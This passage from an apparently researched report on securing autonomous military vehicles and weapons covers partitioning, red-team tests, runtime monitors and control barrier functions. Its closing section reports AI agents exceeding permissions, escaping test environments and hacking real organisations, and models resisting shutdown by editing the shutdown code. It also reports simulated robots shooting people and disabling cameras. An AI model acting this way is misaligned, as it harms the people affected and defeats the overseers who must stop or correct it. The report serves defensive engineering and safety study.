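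Even less is public about a 2024 test on the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle made by Polaris. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, report that even if a red team hacked the vehicle, the team could not make it do anything the operator had not approved. The article does not describe the attacks or say whether the team could block the operator's commands.

The test was also part of a different programme, Assured Micropatching, which develops tools for maintaining compiled software whose source code is no longer available. The Army may therefore have protected the MRZR by patching its software instead of partitioning it like Little Bird's. Without a description of the design, the result is weak evidence about how well partitions resist attack.

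### The Reaper, the Accelerator and Collins Aerospace

DARPA now wants to use its tools on vehicles in service. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced that the Air Force would apply them to the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, under the Resilient Software Systems Capstone programme. Each Capstone project lasts about two years, so if this one started when it was announced in June 2025, it would end around June 2027. The project will assess how resilient the software becomes, and how much time, money and expertise the tools require.

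The Air Force chose the Reaper partly because it expected fewer technical and organisational obstacles than on other aircraft, so a good result would be weaker evidence about aircraft with older or more tangled software. The project also aims to shorten testing, which can take 12 to 18 months for a typical software upgrade. It could do that without showing that the Reaper resists attack better.

DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* also describes a smaller scheme, the Accelerator, which will fund several 18-month projects. In each, a red team will assess a military system, engineers will apply the tools, and a second assessment will measure the effect. DARPA promises this before-and-after comparison only for the Accelerator. Its descriptions of the Capstone mention assessing resilience but not red-team attacks. DARPA's pages on both schemes describe plans but report no results.

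*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, ran its RapidEdge software on seL4. RapidEdge takes a goal from an operator, plans a mission for several drones and steers them. The engineers ran it unmodified in a virtual machine, and it completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included a real processor board. According to Cofer, it behaved in the simulation as it had in an earlier flight demonstration.

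The trial shows that autonomous mission software can run inside a partition without a rewrite, but Cofer reports no attack test, so it doesn't show that the partition resists attack. The trial was also incomplete, because two of RapidEdge's applications ran in the simulation instead of on the board. RapidEdge needs several processor cores, and seL4's multicore support was still in development. Collins planned to add a firewall and a behaviour-monitoring program later.

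### How much the experiment proves

HACMS tested two aircraft and two ground vehicles, and the red team's failure to break into the helicopter is a small sample. If a team of equal skill has probability p of breaking in within six weeks, a single failure rules out only values of p above 95%, at 95% confidence. The later attempts from the camera partition add less evidence than two independent trials would, because the same people attacked the same design.

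The red team had also worked with the builders for years. It reported weaknesses after each phase, and the builders fixed many of them before the next. These fixes made the aircraft safer, but the final design was already adjusted to this team's methods, and a new team might have looked for different weaknesses.

The seL4 proofs did not cover the kernel on the helicopter's Intel processor, although DARPA says that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition. The attack tests are therefore the main evidence that the partition held. The red team could look for flaws in that version of the kernel and for mistakes such as a forgotten channel or a wrong setting. Its failure to escape is modest evidence about attackers in general and better evidence that the engineers configured this aircraft correctly.

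Most of the published accounts come from people with a stake in the result. DARPA paid for the work, Rockwell Collins and Boeing built the aircraft, and seL4's developers wrote much of the technical literature. Mills and colleagues, who include the Army's adviser to DARPA's director, repeat a DARPA estimate that wide use of the tools could remove 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, but they don't explain how DARPA reached it. DARPA also paid the red team, which makes the team's willingness to list remaining faults more valuable.

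The choice of threats also favoured the design. The programme excluded jamming, one of the simplest ways to block a rightful command to an uncrewed vehicle. The four requirements are mostly about who can send messages to whom, which a kernel can enforce. The published attacks concerned flight and the camera, so they provide no direct evidence about releasing a weapon or refusing to release one.

### An AI agent in the untrusted partition

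The experiment worked partly because the helicopter did not need the camera to fly. But a vehicle is supposed to follow the commands of an AI agent that steers it, so an attacker who takes over the agent can change the vehicle's course without escaping the partition.

| Requirement for the mission computer | If the untrusted partition holds an AI agent that steers |
|---|---|
| Only authenticated commands from the ground reach the flight computer | Designers must add an exception for the agent's commands |
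| Keys do not leak | Partitions can still enforce this |
| The flight computer receives no additional messages | Partitions can still block anything outside the agent's permitted commands |
| Untrusted software cannot influence flight | This fails by design |

Little Bird had a mild form of this problem. In one of its navigation modes, the helicopter circles whatever point on the ground the camera is looking at. Aviation Today quotes Darren Cofer, who led the work at Rockwell Collins, as saying that in this mode "the aircraft is being guided by the camera itself". An attacker who controlled the camera could presumably have moved the helicopter by pointing the camera somewhere else. The in-flight geofence check limits how far an attacker could move it this way, and the builders' report gives this mode as one reason for the check.

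A follow-on DARPA project treated the mission planner itself as untrusted. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes a surveillance drone whose planner runs in a virtual machine on seL4. A filter discards any flight plan in the wrong format. One monitor raises an alert if a plan enters a forbidden zone or leaves a permitted one, and another if the planner stops responding. Engineers can add a switch that blocks the plan when a monitor raises an alert. The paper reports that the drone's system withstood a variety of attacks but does not describe them.

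The same arrangement would suit an AI agent but, like the patrol vessel's chart check, it can reject only what someone has written a rule against. A plan to search the wrong half of an area would raise no alert if it had the right format, stayed inside the fence and arrived on time. A monitor can also contain errors about the vehicle, as the ground vehicle's software did about braking.

A red team would therefore need a different measure of success. On Little Bird, escape from the camera partition was a clear test. With an agent, the testers would have to give the red team full control of it and measure the worst the team could do with permitted commands, such as how close they could bring the vehicle to another aircraft or how long they could keep it from its task. The testers would also have to agree in advance how much harm is acceptable. Mills and colleagues list two newer DARPA programmes,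 one to develop red teams for battlefield AI and one to keep robots that run on large AI models within their orders, but give no results from either.

Recovery is also harder when an agent is steering. When the quadcopter's camera software crashed, the vehicle kept flying while the operator restarted the software. If an agent crashes while steering, or the crew shuts it down because they suspect an intruder, something else has to take the controls immediately. Little Bird had a safety pilot for this. An uncrewed vehicle needs a second, simpler controller outside the agent's partition, and that controller becomes part of the trusted computing base.

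## Flight tests of monitors that overrule a controller

Partitions and access lists cannot stop an AI agent that is authorised to set the patrol vessel's heading from running the ship aground. Engineers address this with runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrules a complex controller when the controller's commands become unsafe.

### The Simplex design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the standard arrangement, called Simplex, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Simplex pairs a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a fallback controller that performs worse but is simple enough to verify. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switching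 rule determines when the fallback takes over.

On the patrol vessel, the AI agent is the complex controller, and the fallback could be a short program that turns the ship away from the nearest shoal and slows it down. The switching rule is the hard part because the monitor must act while the fallback can still save the ship. Suppose the fallback needs 300 metres to turn the ship away at 15 knots (about 7.7 metres per second). If the monitor checks once a second and the rudder takes five seconds to move, the ship may travel another 46 metres before the turn begins. The monitor therefore has to switch at least 346 metres from the shoal, while the ship is still in deep water and nothing looks wrong.

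The designer also needs a rule for returning the helm to the agent. If the agent regained it at 347 metres, it could turn towards the shoal again, and control would switch back and forth. The rule might therefore require 500 metres of clear water first.

Sha objects to the alternative of having several teams build different agents and letting them vote. As Foo summarises in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, splitting a development budget between versions can lower reliability as well as raise it, and a simple, reliable core matters more than diversity. The agent's own confidence can't replace a monitor either, because a learned model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered, as Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) point out in *GURU*.

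### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches all at once, which can be abrupt. A control barrier function lets a monitor correct a command gradually. The designer writes a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is zero or more in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For an altitude floor, h is the aircraft's height above the floor. The monitor, also called a safety filter, then requires:

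dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If α is 0.1 per second, h may fall at no more than 0.1 × 100 = 10 m/s at 100 metres above the floor, 5 m/s at 50 metres, and zero at the floor.

The filter picks the command closest to what the pilot or AI agent asked for that still satisfies the rule. A request to descend at 6 m/s from 100 metres passes unchanged. If asked to descend at 25 m/s while turning right, the filter cuts the descent to 10 m/s and leaves the turn unchanged.

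An aircraft that descends as fast as the rule allows follows the curve h = 100e^(−0.1t). It is 50 metres above the floor after about 7 seconds and 10 metres above it after 23, and it never reaches the floor. A larger α allows a faster descent but requires a harder recovery. Following the curve takes an upward acceleration of α²h, which at 100 metres is 1 m/s² when α is 0.1 and 25 m/s² when α is 0.5. The larger acceleration is about 2.5 g on top of normal gravity, which some aircraft could not achieve. The mathematical guarantee holds only if a command that satisfies the rule always exists, so the designer has to choose h and α to suit the machine's physical limits.

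### Guardrails on the VISTA F-16

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a monitor called Guardrails on this aircraft between 9 and 20 September 2024. As far as the developers know, these flights were the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

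Guardrails departs from the textbook method because the exact calculation is slow for something as complicated as an aircraft. It repeatedly simulates what would happen if a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, began immediately. The smallest safety margin in that simulation serves as h. Instead of applying the dh/dt rule and searching for the smallest change, Guardrails blends two commands:

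command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how close to the limit the blending starts. Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally, while at the limit λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a boundary and the backup commands 20 degrees per second away from it. The aircraft still rolls towards the boundary at 25 degrees per second when λ is 0.25, but rolls away from it at 14 degrees per second when λ is 0.9.

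A human pilot flew every test and tried to break the limits in most of them. The team made five flights with 14 test points, which covered the limits singly and in combination.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The commands stayed within the limit, but the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with a mild up-and-down oscillation near the limits |
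| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft flew along the fence without crossing it |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once in a shallow dive | Guardrails banked and pulled up; the pilot then took over and ended the test |
| All three kinds of limit | Attacked them repeatedly, in one case for ten minutes | The fence and floor held, with slight excesses of load |

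The developers count all 14 test points as successes. They do not give the number of interventions, though their graphs show Guardrails taking and returning control several times in a single run. The excess loads occurred because the aircraft's controls respond in a more complicated way than the simple delay used in the model. The model also treats the jet as a point and ignores wind, so the guarantee applies only to the model. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests.

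The oscillation occurred because the team chose to leave the pilot some authority near the limit. Giving the backup more control there could have damped it. An AI agent might handle this shared control differently from a person, for example by changing its commands many times a second. Singletary and colleagues describe Guardrails as suitable for supervising AI controllers too, but these flights did not test that. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) provides the nearest evidence, from a simulation of the VISTA in which a related filter supervised a neural-network pilot.

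### AI agents on the same aircraft

AI agents have flown the VISTA itself, under different safeguards. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, in which agents fought simulated opponents at close quarters and beyond visual range. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 flights in total for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme between December 2022 and September 2023, when an agent first flew against a crewed F-16.

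Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, or just over a second apart if that was their closing speed. The safety pilots aboard the VISTA could disengage the AI independently, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it does not cover the programme's other flights or show how often automatic safeguards activated.

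Those automatic safeguards, called safety trips, disconnect the experimental controller when the flight passes set limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight test, treats them as a second switching monitor behind the one under test, with a human safety pilot as the final backup. The test plan also called for engineers to run every scenario in simulation first. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory calls the design of the trips key to faster testing, and says the team can update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness or safety issues. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes engineers updating the software overnight for a flight the next morning. The main practical benefit of Simplex is that people can keep changing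 the complex part without verifying it again each time.

The opponents and conditions were easier than in combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the VISTA does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. An agent that receives accurate data about a cooperating aircraft has fewer chances to do something dangerous than one that must find an enemy despite jamming.

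DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had also flown a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, part of a programme called VENOM. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot aboard uses a switch to change between human and AI control. The announcement does not describe an automatic monitor or give the number of flights or interventions.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

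The monitor with the longest service record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. It entered service on American F-16s in late 2014. It compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot in Arizona who blacked out in a high-speed manoeuvre. The system had already begun the recovery when he came round and pulled harder himself.

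Crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system can prevent 98% of these fatal crashes, and credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, and the laboratory's lower count is probably from an earlier date. These saves are strong evidence that a monitor can usefully take control of a fast jet in ordinary service. They do not show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily, or how it would perform against a controller trying to defeat it.

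The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". They put the system's main purpose last because pilots might otherwise have switched it off. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists what the first two require. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the jet is too slow, or when a subsystem that supports it has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

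A nuisance is an unnecessary or early intervention. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines a nuisance-free recovery as one that uses the strongest permitted pull and brings the aircraft down exactly to the edge of the forbidden zone. A stronger pull lets the recovery start later. In a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, a jet loses roughly 140 metres while pulling out at 5 g and 270 metres at 3 g, ignoring the roll and any delay. Waiting until the last moment leaves no room for an error in the terrain map, so the designer needs to add a buffer, which brings back some early interventions.

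Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting Auto GCAS to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December that Israel's F-16s would soon receive it.

### Monitoring a whole mission

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail at its task. Suppose the patrol vessel has fuel for 100 nautical miles and needs 80 to visit its remaining checkpoints and return home. The agent proposes to inspect a contact 12 miles off the route. The water along the detour is deep and empty, but the round trip uses 24 miles of fuel and leaves only 76. A monitor that checks only the present state would raise no alarm until the ship was more than 10 miles out and could no longer complete the patrol, whereas one that predicted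 the fuel left after the detour would reject it at the start.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this idea on simulated cars. They defined a mission by its checkpoints, goal, restricted zones and fuel. They then corrupted the high-level commands so that the car might skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or waste fuel without necessarily hitting anything. Before each command took effect, their monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected the command if the car would become unsafe or the mission impossible. They tested each method in 108 runs.

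| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-zone violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission rules, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The margins of error are about 9 percentage points either way, so the improvement from 44% to 73% is clear. The monitor in the third row detected many faults, but the car completed no more missions with it than with no monitor, because by the time it detected a problem, the car usually could not recover. In a smaller trial of 36 runs per method, with a neural network issuing the commands, the look-ahead monitor raised the completion rate from 28% to 75%.

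In all 30 failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had activated but could only slow the car and keep it in its lane. It could not get the car to a checkpoint it had missed. A mission monitor therefore needs a fallback that can plan a new route, and such a program is harder to verify than one that only slows the car.

The monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands in runs without faults, depending on how far ahead it looked. The rate was 8% at the setting Tsai and Hariri preferred. If the patrol vessel's agent sent one good heading a minute through an eight-hour watch, a monitor with that rate would reject about 38 of them. The rate on a ship could be very different, because the study used a simple driving simulator with known rules and a known map.

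### When the monitor is wrong

A monitor that can overrule the helm holds command authority over it, and can therefore block a lawful command. For example, a freighter might be about to ram the patrol vessel when the only escape passes 250 metres from a shoal. The water there is deep enough, but the monitor's rule requires the ship to stay 346 metres from the shoal, so the monitor turns it back towards the freighter. If the designer adds a collision rule, there will be moments when no command satisfies both rules. The designer has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, as the designers of Auto GCAS did when they ranked their requirements.

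A person at the helm should be able to override the monitor, as an F-16 pilot can, but the AI agent should not, or the monitor would stop protecting the ship from the agent. On an uncrewed vessel, a person's override has to come over a radio link, which may be slow or jammed.

The monitor also depends on its sensors. If an altimeter reads 30 metres too high, a control barrier function will let the aircraft descend to 30 metres below the floor, and if it reads 30 metres too low, the function will keep the aircraft at least 30 metres above the floor. A designer who knows the largest possible error can add a margin to cover it, but an attacker can feed in false readings that exceed the margin. A false reading that placed the patrol vessel near a shoal would be enough to make its monitor take the helm away from the crew. Automatic software that acts on one bad sensor can cause a crash, as on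 the Boeing 737 MAX.

Auto GCAS avoids some of this danger by not activating when a supporting subsystem has failed, but the pilot then has no protection when the aircraft is already in trouble. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* describes a jet that lost its main flight and navigation instruments after its navigation unit failed in bad weather near Kunsan, South Korea, in December 2023. A monitor that relied on the same unit would have lost its data at the same time.

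A Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS was lost on 6 January 2026, which added to pressure to install the system. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had described a mission computer fault that hid his flight path and altitude. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS could not have acted if the mission computer had failed, because it uses that computer's data. If he is right, a single fault could disable both the monitor and the pilot's display. A separate altitude sensor and a second path to the flight controls would reduce the problem, but would add wiring and parts to maintain.

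### Why "the wrong target" is harder than an altitude limit

Some rules about a gun fit a control barrier function well. To stop the barrel from swinging across the wheelhouse, the designer can let h be the angle between the barrel and the forbidden arc. With α at 1 per second, a barrel 20 degrees from the arc may turn towards it at no more than 20 degrees per second. The mount can measure the angle, and the motors can slow the barrel in time.

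"Do not fire at the wrong target" has no such measurement behind it. A contact is either a hostile boat or a fishing boat, and there is no distance between the two that shrinks as the ship approaches a mistake. The designer could try using an AI model's estimate p that the contact is hostile:

h = p − 0.99

This has the form of a safety function but few of the useful properties of one. The estimate may jump from 0.995 to 0.2 in a single camera frame, when the boat turns and its nets come into view, so dh/dt gives no warning. Moving the gun does not make the boat more or less hostile, so the filter cannot make a small correction and can only permit or refuse the shot. If the model has mistaken the fishing boat for an attacker, h is positive and the monitor approves the shot.

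| | Altitude floor | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor needs to know | Height | What the contact is, and whether orders permit an attack |
| Where that comes from | An altimeter | Cameras, an AI classifier, intelligence and human judgement |
| Warning before a violation | The height falls steadily | Often none |
| Possible correction | A slower descent | Holding fire |
| After a violation | The aircraft may still climb | Nobody can recall the shot |

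Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety rules refer to objects and the relations between them, but cameras supply pixels, so an AI model has to infer the objects and relations with some uncertainty. They propose that the model report its evidence and uncertainty with each object, and answer "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the monitor does not treat a guess as a fact. They set out a research agenda and did not test a weapon. Even a perfect description of the boat would not be enough to decide whether attacking it was lawful, because that also depends on the ship's orders and on what the people aboard the boat are doing.

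A designer can still enforce the parts of the rule that a machine can measure. The interlock can require that the gun point at the track the officer selected, that the track be less than three seconds old, and that no friendly transponder be within 500 metres of it. Each condition rules out some mistakes, and requiring an officer to approve each shot adds another check. None of these checks catches the mistake if the officer selects a fishing boat because the display has labelled it hostile.

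## Tests and incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permissions

Partitions, interlocks and monitors all guard against an agent that exceeds its permissions. AI agents repeatedly exceeded theirs on computer networks in 2026, but news coverage up to December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed case of an AI system taking over or blocking a weapon or vehicle subsystem against its operators' authority.

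The lack of published cases is weak evidence that this has never happened. Armed forces rarely publish weapon faults, and a crew whose command was refused might record the refusal as a sensor fault. AI agents have also spent far less time controlling real weapons than working on computer networks.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses what seems to be the closest case in the news, a CNN report of 18 September about the American military during the war with Iran. The report appears to concern false intelligence from an AI system about a Chinese ship. An AI system that misleads an officer can cause a wrongful attack, but the officer still gives the order, so no subsystem acts without authority.

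### The drone that "killed its operator"

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated test in which an AI-powered drone killed its operator. In the version The War Zone published, the drone had identified its operators as an obstacle to its mission. The story spread widely online.

Hamilton's account described a test that never took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that on 2 June the Society added a notice to its website, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". The simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, and Hamilton told the Society that the Air Force had never run it. Vice added that the Air Force had not run it as a computer simulation either.

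Hamilton still called the outcome plausible. His is an informed opinion about how a badly specified goal could go wrong, but it is no better evidence of what AI systems do than the invented patrol vessel.

### Incidents on computer networks in 2026

The table covers four sets of incidents, all of which happened while companies or a government institute were training or testing AI models.

| Incident | Permission held | Boundary crossed | Who noticed | After how long |
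|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Find public statistics on medicine spending | An agent reached internal files, though no individual patient records | OpenAI, in an internal review | Up to 54 days; OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Take a hacking test in a closed environment | Agents left the environment and attacked an outside company | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it three days after the attack ended; OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days after that |
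| Misconfigured evaluations (Anthropic) | Take cybersecurity tests | Models broke into the systems of real organisations | Anthropic disclosed the breaches | Three to four months for the earliest |
| 122 test runs (UK AI Security Institute) | Take cybersecurity tests with live internet access | Agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 runs | The institute, from unusual data transfers | It isolated the machines within an hour of detection |

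An OpenAI agent breached Medicare on 19 June. OpenAI had noted the breach internally by 12 August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was researching spending on skin medicines in Victoria and found another way in after the normal route failed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

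Outsiders noticed the Hugging Face attack sooner because it was much larger. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. MyJoyOnline reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, announced on 16 July that someone using autonomous AI had hacked it, and that OpenAI admitted its role nearly a week later. The attack is also the best-documented incident because two independent research firms published reports on it alongside OpenAI's (Forlini, 2026).

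OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. According to CyberScoop, which cites the company's report, agents in separate test environments were leaving notes for each other in a shared internal service from 12 May. By 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, agents had reached the public internet. An internal team saw activity on the shared service.

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* later put the number at four and reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in cybersecurity experiments. On 9 October, Anthropic described further cases, several from ordinary use inside the company. The cases included submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach protected data. The Eurasia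 Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, "is not yet sufficient or fully robust on its own".

According to the same article, the British institute's one-hour response time began when staff spotted the unusual transfers on 28 July. Some of the actions may have happened well before then, so the response may not be as much faster than OpenAI's as it looks. The article reports no resulting harm outside the tests.

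The public record depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet about agents that hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year and confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. By the time of the Australian hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It was using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

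*The 'War Games' Problem*, by a legal scholar, argues against calling these agents rogue. In its view, software given a goal but no stated limits will try every available option, so the fault lies with developers who left the limits out. This explains some cases, but in others there were limits and nothing enforced them well enough. The Medicare portal refused the agent's request, and Anthropic's models worked around existing restrictions. These cases support keeping the permission check outside the model.

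Testing can also reveal this problem before a model is released. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This suggests that training had not removed the behaviour from one of the most advanced models of the time.

### Language models that run robots

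The nearest evidence about physical machines comes from Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, in which a language model controlled a robot dog. The model patrolled a room using the robot's camera and sending movement commands. Pressing a red button in the room would shut the robot down at its next action. In 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, the model saw a person press the button and prevented the shutdown, for example by changing the code that controlled the shutdown.

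Ten trials are too few to estimate the rate reliably. If the trials were independent, 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%. The experiment does show that a model can defeat a stop button that works through software the model can edit. A switch that cut power to the motors would have stopped the dog regardless of any changes the model made to the software.

Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in an earlier software test by Palisade Research and found that the model resisted in order to finish what it treated as its main task. The resistance stopped when the instructions stated that allowing shutdown took priority. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that one model, Grok 4, accounted for most of the resistance in a study of thirteen models.

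*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. On the simulated robot dog, such an instruction reduced the interference but did not eliminate it. Whether or not the agent is given such an instruction, the patrol vessel's crew needs a control that removes the agent from the helm and that the agent cannot change.

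*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes a later experiment in which five models controlled an armed robot in simulation. The models were told to deliver a package, then encountered something unexpected in the way. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone.

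The Romanian news report *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026) adds that in three runs of a scene with a vandal, GPT-5.6 entered a staff-only room, switched off cameras and removed restrictions on its own movement, although the delivery required none of this. It also reports that in the scene with the beaten worker, the model shot the attacker in 7 of 10 runs when told only to deliver the package, but in 1 of 10 when told that it was in a simulation. The samples are small, but they suggest that a model may behave better when told it is in a test.

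The opposite danger is a robot that obeys a harmful order. In September 2026, the company Robocurve asked three models to perform five dangerous tasks with real robot arms, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll. On the other four tasks, it and GPT-6 Astra together attempted 158 of 160 trials. Anyone who could give these robots orders could have used them to cause harm, so a model's refusals are a poor substitute for restricting who can command it.

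The two newer DARPA programmes listed by Mills and colleagues address these problems. SAFRON (Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments) covers the robots, and SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) covers the red teams.

### What carries over to a ship

Overly broad permissions could cause the same trouble on a ship. The Medicare agent needed only one set of public figures but had enough access to search for a way around a refusal. The simulated delivery robot was armed, although its task was only to carry a package. A shipbuilder could make the same mistake by giving an agent a general connection to the ship's network when it needs only weather reports. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, helps even when nobody can predict the agent's behaviour. For example, GPT-5.6 could not have shot the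 protester in the simulation if the robot had been unarmed.

Isolation can also fail on a ship in much the same way. ORX, an association that records operational losses, reports that OpenAI intended the test environment's isolation to be a safeguard and later acknowledged that its monitoring was inadequate. The agents that left each other notes in May were in separate environments, but all could write to the same internal service. On a ship, a server that distributes charts and software updates could become a similar shared channel that the designer's drawing does not show.

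Late discovery is also a risk with the interlock. The crew would see a wrong turn on the compass within seconds, but they might not notice a change to the interlock's conditions for weeks, until an officer gave a lawful order to fire and nothing happened. They could find such a change earlier by testing the firing path without ammunition at the start of each watch.

Even a few seconds can be too long on a moving ship. The Eurasia Review article proposes measuring the whole response, from detecting a problem to confirming that the intervention worked, against the time left before serious harm. Suppose the officer takes 30 seconds to notice a bad heading, decide what to do and take the helm. At 15 knots, the ship covers about 230 metres in that time. If it then needs 300 metres to turn away from a shoal, the officer must start responding at least 530 metres out. The automatic monitor in the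 earlier example could start responding as late as 346 metres out.

Other features of the network incidents do not carry over to a well-designed ship. A web service usually acts on any request its software accepts. The ship's gun also needs the officer's consent on a separate line, and a mechanical stop can prevent the barrel from pointing at the wheelhouse, whatever command a computer sends. An agent that got past one program would still face these barriers, which it could not rewrite.

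Dedicated links also limit how much an agent can try. Hugging Face described agents that tried thousands of methods at once over the internet. The patrol vessel's agent has a link that accepts only headings, speeds and suggested contacts, so it would be unable to use most of those methods. The software at the other end also handles far fewer kinds of input than a public website, so testers can check it more thoroughly.

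An agent could still affect the ship without being aboard. In the British tests, one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to win approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code. If the project had supplied part of a ship's software and the maintainer had accepted the change, the code could have come aboard in a routine update. The ship's security therefore depends partly on the people ashore who review updates.

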